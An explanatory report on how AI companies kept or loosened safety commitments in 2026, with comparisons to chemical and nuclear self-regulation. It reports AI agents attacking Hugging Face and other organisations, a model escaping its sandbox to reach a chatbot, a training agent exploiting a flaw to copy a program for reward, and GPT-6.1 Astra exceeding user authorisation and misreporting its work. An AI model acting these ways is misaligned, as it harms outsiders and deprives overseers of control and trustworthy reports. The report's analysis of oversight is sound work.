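When Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to admit outside evaluators in September 2026, he spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI named its first four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

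| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of its terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models while OpenAI trains them | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |
| METR | The alignment and monitoring of models in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
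| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks, starting in early December |

Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that all this is well short of what an employee can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Those messages might show what executives knew and when, which an assessor can hardly learn from a model's test scores.

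OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can use a set procedure to get official statements about what they learn informally. An employee who wants to warn an outsider about a manager may still stay silent, especially after the dismissals in October.

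OpenAI has legitimate reasons to be careful. An assessor who later joins a rival could take trade secrets along, and Reuters reported in October that AI companies have been worrying about this. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. The company also says that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

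Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its description of the terms largely matches what the assessors have published. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the work is valuable, but finds that it falls short of what Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI connected the programme to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

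Even if Mowshowitz is right that this is a retreat, Altman's promise still had some effect. Within about two months, OpenAI let in more outsiders than before, though no law required it to. But the Hugging Face attack, the Accord and the threat of state lawsuits also put pressure on OpenAI to do so. The company conceded the least on the details of the access, which the promise had left to it.

### Who pays, who sees the findings and who may publish them

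Transluce has published the clearest terms. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a workspace. This removes the usual worry that an auditor will be gentle with a paying client. But Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment, and OpenAI has not yet settled the details. An assessor in that position might soften a criticism to keep its access.

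OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask to see more during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce may then tell the public what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

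The new terms with Transluce improve on the summer's exercise, in which METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. OpenAI could then redact sensitive material, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own that it had done so. OpenAI can still ask Transluce to remove non-public information, but readers should at least learn if the restrictions seriously weakened the report.

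The agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that only OpenAI's employees use. This is a large exception, because a company's newest model usually spends some time in internal use, and the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay makes sense for a flaw that others could exploit, but it could also let a company launch a model before customers hear what an assessor thought of it.

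OpenAI's directors will see more than the public, because Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. If talks with executives about access fail, Transluce can also take the dispute directly to the committee. The findings will cover only the material OpenAI lets Transluce examine, but they will reach directors without an executive first deciding whether to pass them on.

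Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January 2027. If Transluce writes quickly, OpenAI's committee could have an outsider's findings in time for the compliance review that the Accord's signatories aim to hold by 31 January. But only the committee's minutes, or a question that delayed a launch, could show that any director had acted on those findings.

It is also unclear whether embedded researchers count as the external auditor that the Accord requires by 31 December. Apollo and Transluce have narrower tasks than auditing all of OpenAI's safety controls. OpenAI says only that the assessments "support" its commitments.

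From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, an auditing research group that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, supported the bill and argues that a credible audit depends on secure access to information the company does not publish. Developers will still hire their own auditors, as companies do for their financial accounts.

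A draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would end OpenAI's control over which assessors it admits and what they can see. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two rival bills that would rely on independent organisations instead, and consider it the strongest of the three. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, so OpenAI will keep that control until then.

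## What companies decided when a commitment became costly

Outside assessors can warn directors about a model, but the company still has to give up time or money to act on the warning. OpenAI and Anthropic did so several times in 2026, holding back models, stopping training runs and, in one case, cancelling a launch. Both had published safety frameworks by then, but there were also security incidents, state investigations and bad publicity in the same months, any of which could also have made executives more careful.

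### Three tests of cause

A commitment probably caused a decision if the company had written down the trigger beforehand, cited the commitment when explaining the decision, and had no other sufficient reason for it, such as an incident, government action or a commercial motive.

None of these tests is conclusive. A long framework has so many conditions that a company can often find one that supports what it already wanted to do. Executives may cite a commitment because it sounds better than fear of a lawsuit. Nobody can rerun a decision without the incident that preceded it. Suppose ten developers each have a serious accident, and eight would delay their next launch even without a framework, while nine delay it with one. All nine can truthfully cite their frameworks, even though the frameworks changed only one decision.

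When a company retreats from a promise, the comparable evidence is whether it said in advance when it might loosen the promise, whether it admitted loosening it, and what it stood to gain.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld from the public a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was more capable than any it had released before. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave access to a consortium of technology companies under the name Project Glasswing. In the model's system card, a report on its tests, Anthropic attributed the decision to a "large increase in capabilities" and said that the partners would use the model for defensive cybersecurity.

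The decision resembles an if-then commitment, but Anthropic had not written down the condition that would trigger it. Williams and Freund point out that in February the company had removed all mention of cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Even before that, the policy had no formal cyber threshold and only listed cyber operations as a capability Anthropic was assessing. Williams and Freund guessed that the company had come to think a cyber catastrophe unlikely. Within two months of the removal, Anthropic was withholding its best model, largely because of what the model could do to other people's software.

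Anthropic had other reasons to limit access to Mythos Preview. If criminals had used the model in a major attack, the company could have lost customers and faced new laws. Serving a small group of large partners also takes less computing power than serving the general public, and those partners may become good customers. The framework may still have helped indirectly, by making staff more likely to propose restrictions. Ocasio observed that executives often fail to consider a response that nobody has proposed to them, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff were used to testing models before release and discussing restrictions.

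Anthropic presented the decision as the company's own and did not name the people who made it. It said the findings would inform how it released later models, and it has since released several, most recently Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The restriction seems to have provided valuable time to prepare safeguards and for defenders to fix flaws, but Anthropic had never promised to impose it.

### Astra reaches a written threshold

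OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the best evidence that a commitment influenced a costly decision. Its Preparedness Framework defined the Critical level for cyberattacks well before Astra existed. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the lower High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

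OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after several days of strong test results, the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. The next day it announced stricter controls, paused any work on Astra that did not meet them, and cited the framework as the reason. The test results led to restrictions within days, as is supposed to happen under an if-then commitment.

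By 1 September OpenAI was sure. Astra had solved every task in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it.

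Whether OpenAI fully kept its promise is debatable. It had promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It chose the reading of that promise that interrupted less of its work, and paused only the work that fell short of the new controls. OpenAI could argue that these controls were the safeguards it had to specify, and that it had not yet confirmed the Critical level. A stricter reader might doubt that anyone can work out adequate safeguards for an unprecedented danger overnight.

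Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could mistakenly slow or stop ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

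The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is less clear. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other defences might still catch the requests that the models did not refuse. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra did in none.

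The UK government's AI Security Institute got a conflicting result. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the institute's simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. Both the institute and OpenAI ran these tests with the cyber safeguards off, so the safeguards can't explain the conflict. Perhaps Astra avoids some kinds of misbehaviour but not others. Customers use a version with the safeguards on, so the institute's result does not prove that the launch was a mistake, but it does show that a judgement of "sufficient" depends heavily on which tests a company runs.

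OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Its models had attacked Hugging Face weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company about the attack, and that other states had also contacted it. The federal government seems to have had less influence. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay.

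Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, however, and OpenAI treated it differently from its other models. After the attack, the company required closer monitoring of training and tests with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Once it suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level, it extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The attack can explain why OpenAI became more careful in general, but it explains less well why the company added a rule for Astra alone on the day it announced that the model might have reached that level. The written threshold probably did influence that decision.

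OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, so its effect on any particular executive is a matter of inference.

### Training pauses after the agent incidents

OpenAI stopped other work that summer for reasons less closely connected to its framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the Hugging Face attack it stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It soon restored code execution in a limited, more secure form, then reviewed each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were on hold for longer.

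OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the attack and the evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. The attack is the more likely cause of the two-week pause, because if the pause began in late July, it was over or nearly over by 6 August, when OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. That conclusion could, however, help explain why the largest run stayed on hold for more than two weeks after 6 August.

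Engineers also had a practical reason to stop. OpenAI's investigation found that some of its training might have rewarded the behaviour behind the attack. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward for completing the task. More training of that kind could have taught models to break into more systems, so even a company that didn't care about its promises might have paused.

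The framework gave executives little guidance here. OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond the framework, which had concentrated on deployment. OpenAI's closest monitoring had covered employees' coding agents and the largest training runs, but not every test in which a model could use tools. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power of the work it covers, and says that the tighter security has caused great cost and delay to its research.

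In September executives had to decide again. On the 16th, OpenAI published six reports of models misbehaving. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, in Hürriyet Daily News, quotes the company's view that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Four days later, a research model meant to be offline found a way to reach a public chatbot during training. Mint reports that monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes and that they stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

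In August OpenAI had published a standard for such cases. After a highest-priority monitoring alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. The September alert may not have had that priority, but if it did, staff took roughly two hours too long. Outsiders can make this comparison only because the standard set a specific time limit.

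OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, testing them, and using them with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement to 23 October. So for about three weeks after the pause ended, the public had reason to think it was still in force. If a company wants credit for a pause, it should probably also announce promptly when the pause ends.

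The pause led to repairs. OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems before it resumed. By its own assessment, it also found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

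When training resumed, the most advanced models no longer had access to the open internet. They now practise on stored copies of websites and in simulated online environments. According to Сизов, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler had doubted that cutting off the internet would be worth the burden for a company that did it alone. But Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. In Wildeford's prisoner's dilemma, each company needs some assurance that its rival will be careful too. OpenAI and Anthropic could each see the other accept a similar burden, although nothing suggests that they had agreed to do so.

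OpenAI was also under pressure from journalists. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public. In the spring, for instance, its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. Company officials knew and chose not to disclose it, and OpenAI later defended this decision by saying the episode was not a security incident. Altman had also publicly backed Amodei's call for a slower pace eight days before the September pause, so he would have found it awkward to carry on as usual.

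Anthropic's pause that summer is harder to trace to a commitment. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares it with OpenAI's pause. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Six months before that post, it had dropped its pledge to pause.

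Both companies paused after their agents attacked outsiders, although their written promises differed. This suggests that a sufficiently embarrassing incident is enough to make a company pause. The comparison is rough because both companies also employ safety researchers who would have argued for a pause under any policy.

Anthropic later decided to postpone its next training run until January, although no comparable attack had preceded the decision and no written threshold required it. When Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, investors had already bought their shares, so it could not hurt the share sale, but he now had to answer to public shareholders. As of early December, the delay is still only a plan. In January, Anthropic could start the run, postpone it again or give a different explanation.

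### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model, in October as planned (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always tell them accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model that reached the chatbot in September was a different one.

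The problem came partly from making the model more persistent. Jain said that OpenAI had reduced the model's "laziness", its tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult. A persistent model is more useful, but it may also keep going when it should ask for permission. OpenAI therefore had to choose between persistence and obedience. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not identify.

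No published threshold covers these faults. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities, but not whether a model misleads users about finished work. On the day it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use. Jain's "bar" may be a similar standard for public releases. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the model missed a fixed standard or one that executives had raised after the summer's problems.

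OpenAI had commercial reasons both to withhold the model and to release it. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so customers already had a strong model and OpenAI lost less by withholding the next one. An agent that misreports its work is also a poor product, safety aside. But the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. The company could have blamed the delay on engineering, but its head of safety explained the faults to a newspaper.

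Cancelling a model goes further than restricting one, so this case is stronger evidence than most that safety staff can influence a launch. It is weaker evidence about the framework, because although Jain explained the decision, OpenAI did not say who made it or whether anyone senior had wanted to go ahead. The company has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that did best in December on Gray Swan's test of exploiting loopholes. That result is consistent with a real effort to fix the problem.

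### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI's most specific early promise, which required money more than restraint, was to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people who knew the team's situation, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving 20%. Jan Leike had already resigned with a similar complaint. Altman responded publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", but published no figures.

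The promise was hard to check, even though it named a percentage, because OpenAI never explained how it would count. Suppose the company had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. The team might expect 20,000 at once, or 5,000 a year for four years. If the company had 400,000 chips a year later, 20,000 would be 5% of the total, and 5,000 just over 1%. Executives who meant to keep the promise could have disagreed by a factor of four about how many chips it required.

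OpenAI had not written down any condition that would release it from the pledge, and it never announced that it was abandoning it. It probably wanted the chips for its products, since any chip the team used could have trained or run one, and demand for ChatGPT was growing fast. This is about as close to policy–practice decoupling as the public evidence gets, although that evidence depends on unnamed sources and one departing leader.

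By August 2026 OpenAI was spending roughly 20% extra on monitoring, at least for the work that required it. This figure measures something different from the share of computing promised to the Superalignment team, and it covers only part of the company's computing. But a training run could not go ahead without monitoring, so researchers who wanted the run had to pay for it, whereas nobody had to delay anything when the Superalignment team got less computing than it was promised.

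### Looser clauses and weaker verbs

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

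These conditions are better than nothing, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. The clause also means that the least careful developer can lead other companies to weaken their safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10. OpenAI is at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with the same clause could then cite OpenAI's drop to justify its own drop to 5, without having looked at the rival.

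OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. It promised to acknowledge publicly if it did, and it has made no such acknowledgement. In August 2026 it tightened the controls on Astra. So the exception has not yet weakened any known launch decision, but it immediately gave executives an argument for going ahead that the previous version of the framework had not provided. The same revision removed persuasion from the abilities that the framework tracks. Until then, a high enough persuasion score could have stopped a release. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

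xAI made a smaller change to its wording. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version in August. The draft described what the company would do if it learned of an imminent catastrophe involving its models, such as temporarily shutting down a system. In the final version, these are things that it may do. An executive who left the system running would have broken the promise in the draft but would be following the final version exactly. Stelling and colleagues had good reason to give firm commitments higher scores than phrases of this kind.

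Lawyers often prefer "may" to "would", and a company can't foresee every emergency. A temporary shutdown might itself be dangerous if a hospital depended on the model, but xAI could have written an exception for such cases and kept "would" for the rest. It isn't publicly known who asked for the change or whether Elon Musk saw it. No emergency at the time explains it, so the most likely reasons are ordinary legal caution or a wish for more discretion.

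### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

As Williams and Freund recount, Anthropic used to present its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it removed that language. It argued mainly that the risk depends on all the leading developers together. It said that if it stopped alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

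The argument depends on comparing the risk of going ahead with the risk of pausing, and nobody can do that precisely. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 4% with Anthropic among the leaders and 5% without it. If releasing a model with inadequate safeguards adds 0.5 percentage points, going ahead is safer than pausing, because the total is 4.5%. Adding 2 points would bring the total to 6%, and Anthropic should then pause even though a less careful rival would take over. Anthropic's executives have to estimate the real numbers while their company earns billions from going ahead.

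Williams and Freund argue that a pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have led others to act. A report that finds the risk unacceptably high while defending the release is unlikely to have the same effect. They add that if the problem really is a lack of collective action, then by its own logic Anthropic must push harder for regulation than it had been.

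Critics objected less to the argument than to how Anthropic had presented the old promise. Many people believed the pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them, although the policy had always contained an exception. In the first version, the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe. The much broader exception in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

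Karnofsky calls Anthropic's old commitments "implied", while some critics say they were stronger than the company's defenders now suggest. The charge of broken trust does not depend entirely on who is right. People may have taken jobs at Anthropic, or defended it in public, because they thought it would stop. If they then learned that an important promise was softer than it looked, they have less reason to rely on the next one.

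Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI but in their own names, saw three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the pledge and paused, or kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that each new model added hardly any risk. They thought the third option was best, which was to drop the pledge, explain why, and add other measures. They share some of the critics' distrust and worry that other companies will use Anthropic's example to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything in return.

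One change they describe is to Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, the company started from strong safeguards for future models and could weaken them if its rivals did not keep up. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same safeguards, but the burden of arguing for an exception has moved from the executive who wants to go ahead to the colleague who wants to slow down.

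The events of 2026 have not tested Anthropic's prediction about losing the lead. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and then most of it for 11 days, and it remained a leading developer. But Karnofsky had feared a pause that might last years. A company can catch up after two weeks, especially if its rival is also repairing its defences.

### Attention, evasion or both

When a company openly revises a commitment, that is good evidence that its leaders paid attention to it. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Karnofsky had been pressing for a rewrite for a year. By the time the policy was revised, the people with the most power over the company had presumably considered what the pledge might require of them more carefully than when they first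 made it.

Anthropic's executives may have changed the policy because they were paying attention to what it would require. The company wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", where the requirements would have become hardest to meet. An executive who sees that keeping a promise will cost a year of revenue has a strong motive to rewrite it, so attention to a commitment can lead directly to evasion.

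Anthropic's conduct gives some reason for a more favorable view. It could have defined its strictest safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. Loose definitions would have drawn little outside attention, far less than dropping the pledge did. Since then the company has withheld one model from the public, paused some training and delayed a new run, none of which its policy required. These choices suggest that its leaders still take safety seriously, but the same leaders can reverse them. The old pledge was attractive because it did not depend on what leaders wanted at the time or on quarterly results.

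In the February revision, Anthropic's leaders therefore probably both paid attention to the pledge and escaped from it, and they said so openly. OpenAI's handling of the computing-power pledge was worse in every respect, since its leaders seem to have let the pledge lapse without a public decision. When a company retreats openly, directors, staff and legislators at least have a decision they can object to.

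| Decision | Did the company write down a trigger beforehand? | Did it cite the commitment? | What else could explain the decision? | Likely influence of the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No; its policy had no cyber threshold | It cited the model's abilities | Fear of misuse and scandal; fewer customers to serve | Small and indirect |
| OpenAI classes Astra as Critical and restricts it, August–September 2026 | Yes | Yes, by name | The Hugging Face attack; state investigations | Substantial, though perhaps not decisive |
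| OpenAI pauses training, July–August 2026 | Only for the Critical level | Yes, along with the attack | The attack; training that rewarded bad behaviour | Small for the two-week pause, larger for the run held until 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | Only a rule on stopping after serious alerts | It cited the incident | A second escape; press reports | Small |
| Anthropic pauses some training, summer 2026 | No; it had dropped its pledge | It cited security and alignment work | Break-ins at three organisations | Small |
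| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No published pass mark | It cited an internal "bar" | A faulty product; a strong model already on sale | Unclear; safety staff mattered more than the framework |
| Anthropic delays its next training run, November 2026 | No | It cited higher safety standards | Security work that was not ready | Unclear, and the delay is not over |
| OpenAI gives its safety team less than 20% of its computing power, 2023–24 | An amount, but no schedule and no exception | No public decision | Demand for chips | The promise failed |
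| OpenAI allows itself to adjust to rivals, April 2025 | The clause is itself a trigger for loosening | Yes, in a published revision | Competition | No known use so far |
| xAI changes "would" to "may", 2025 | No | The new wording replaced the old | Legal caution; a wish for freedom | The promise gave way before any emergency |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | An exception existed, but Anthropic did not use it | Yes, at length | Competition; requirements it could not meet alone | It got leaders' attention but did not bind them |

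## What voluntary codes did to boards and executives in other industries

Older industries offer better evidence than AI does of whether a voluntary code changes what companies do. In the American chemical industry, some companies joined a voluntary safety code and others didn't, and the government collected pollution figures from both. Nuclear power has no such comparison group, but its code puts unusually direct pressure on chief executives.

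### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed most people did not distinguish between companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices.

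*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the codes prescribed procedures but not results. A member had to keep reducing waste, but it chose its own target and could in principle start with office paper. Each year the chief executive signed the company's assessment of its progress and sent it to the association. Executives also met at association events, where those from leading companies could press the laggards. No outsider had to check the assessments, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the codes. One member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of sanctions was partly due to antitrust law, which limits how far competitors may punish one another.

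King and Lenox used the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories report their emissions, to follow 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that amount. They then compared how much members and non-members improved each year.

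Members started out dirtier than comparable non-members and improved more slowly. When King and Lenox tracked individual companies as they joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies had changed their membership. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but it was non-members that began cutting faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it.

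Companies choose whether to join, which makes any such comparison difficult. If companies with hard-to-clean factories joined to deflect criticism, their slow progress would reveal little about the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this with instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a company joins but do not directly affect how much a particular plant pollutes. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, but would not directly make its Louisiana plant cleaner. If the Louisiana plant does improve after Dow joins for that reason, the programme probably caused the improvement.

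The published study covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants whose owners had joined emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners had not. The average plant cut its pollution by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. The earlier version of the study, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found no significant average effect, with plausible values ranging from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The method would also fail if, for example, Dow's engineers applied what they learned at a plant in New Jersey to one in Louisiana, but that would tend to make members look cleaner, so it can't easily explain the poor result.

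Membership does seem to have reduced accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents, or about 15% if the underlying accident rate is the same, which is still a real benefit. Perhaps executives cared more about accidents than routine emissions because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and can kill its staff, whereas much of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours.

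King and Lenox had argued that such a programme needed penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited their research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. From 2005 the association required members to have outside certification. Auditors visited headquarters and a sample of plants to check that each company had a system for managing safety and pollution, but companies did not have to keep emissions below a set limit to be certified.

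Two studies tested whether certification helped by comparing how members and non-members changed after 2005. If members had cut emissions by 12% and non-members by 11%, for example, certification could account for at most one percentage point. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Serious accidents are rare enough that the second study could have missed a small benefit. Still, the auditors checked whether companies had the right procedures, and a company can follow those perfectly without reducing its emissions.

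### Nuclear inspections and the chief executives' meeting

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in March 1979, a presidential commission told the American nuclear industry to set and police its own standards alongside stricter regulation. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

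The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the site and another week or two writing up and discussing their findings. They watched people work, including operators handling simulated emergencies, and avoided checklists because these encourage staff to tick boxes.

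INPO gave each site a grade that the public never saw, from 1 (the best) to 5. Every year its president took the 26 utility chief executives into a private room and told them all the grades. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 would mean shutting the site down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, it congratulated only the sites with a 1.

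This meeting seems to have held executives' attention. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that he always knew what was going on at the company's two nuclear reactors in Michigan, but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," he said. His comparison is useful because it involves two parts of the same company. But nuclear plants are more dangerous and more heavily regulated than coal plants, so he would probably have watched them more closely even without INPO.

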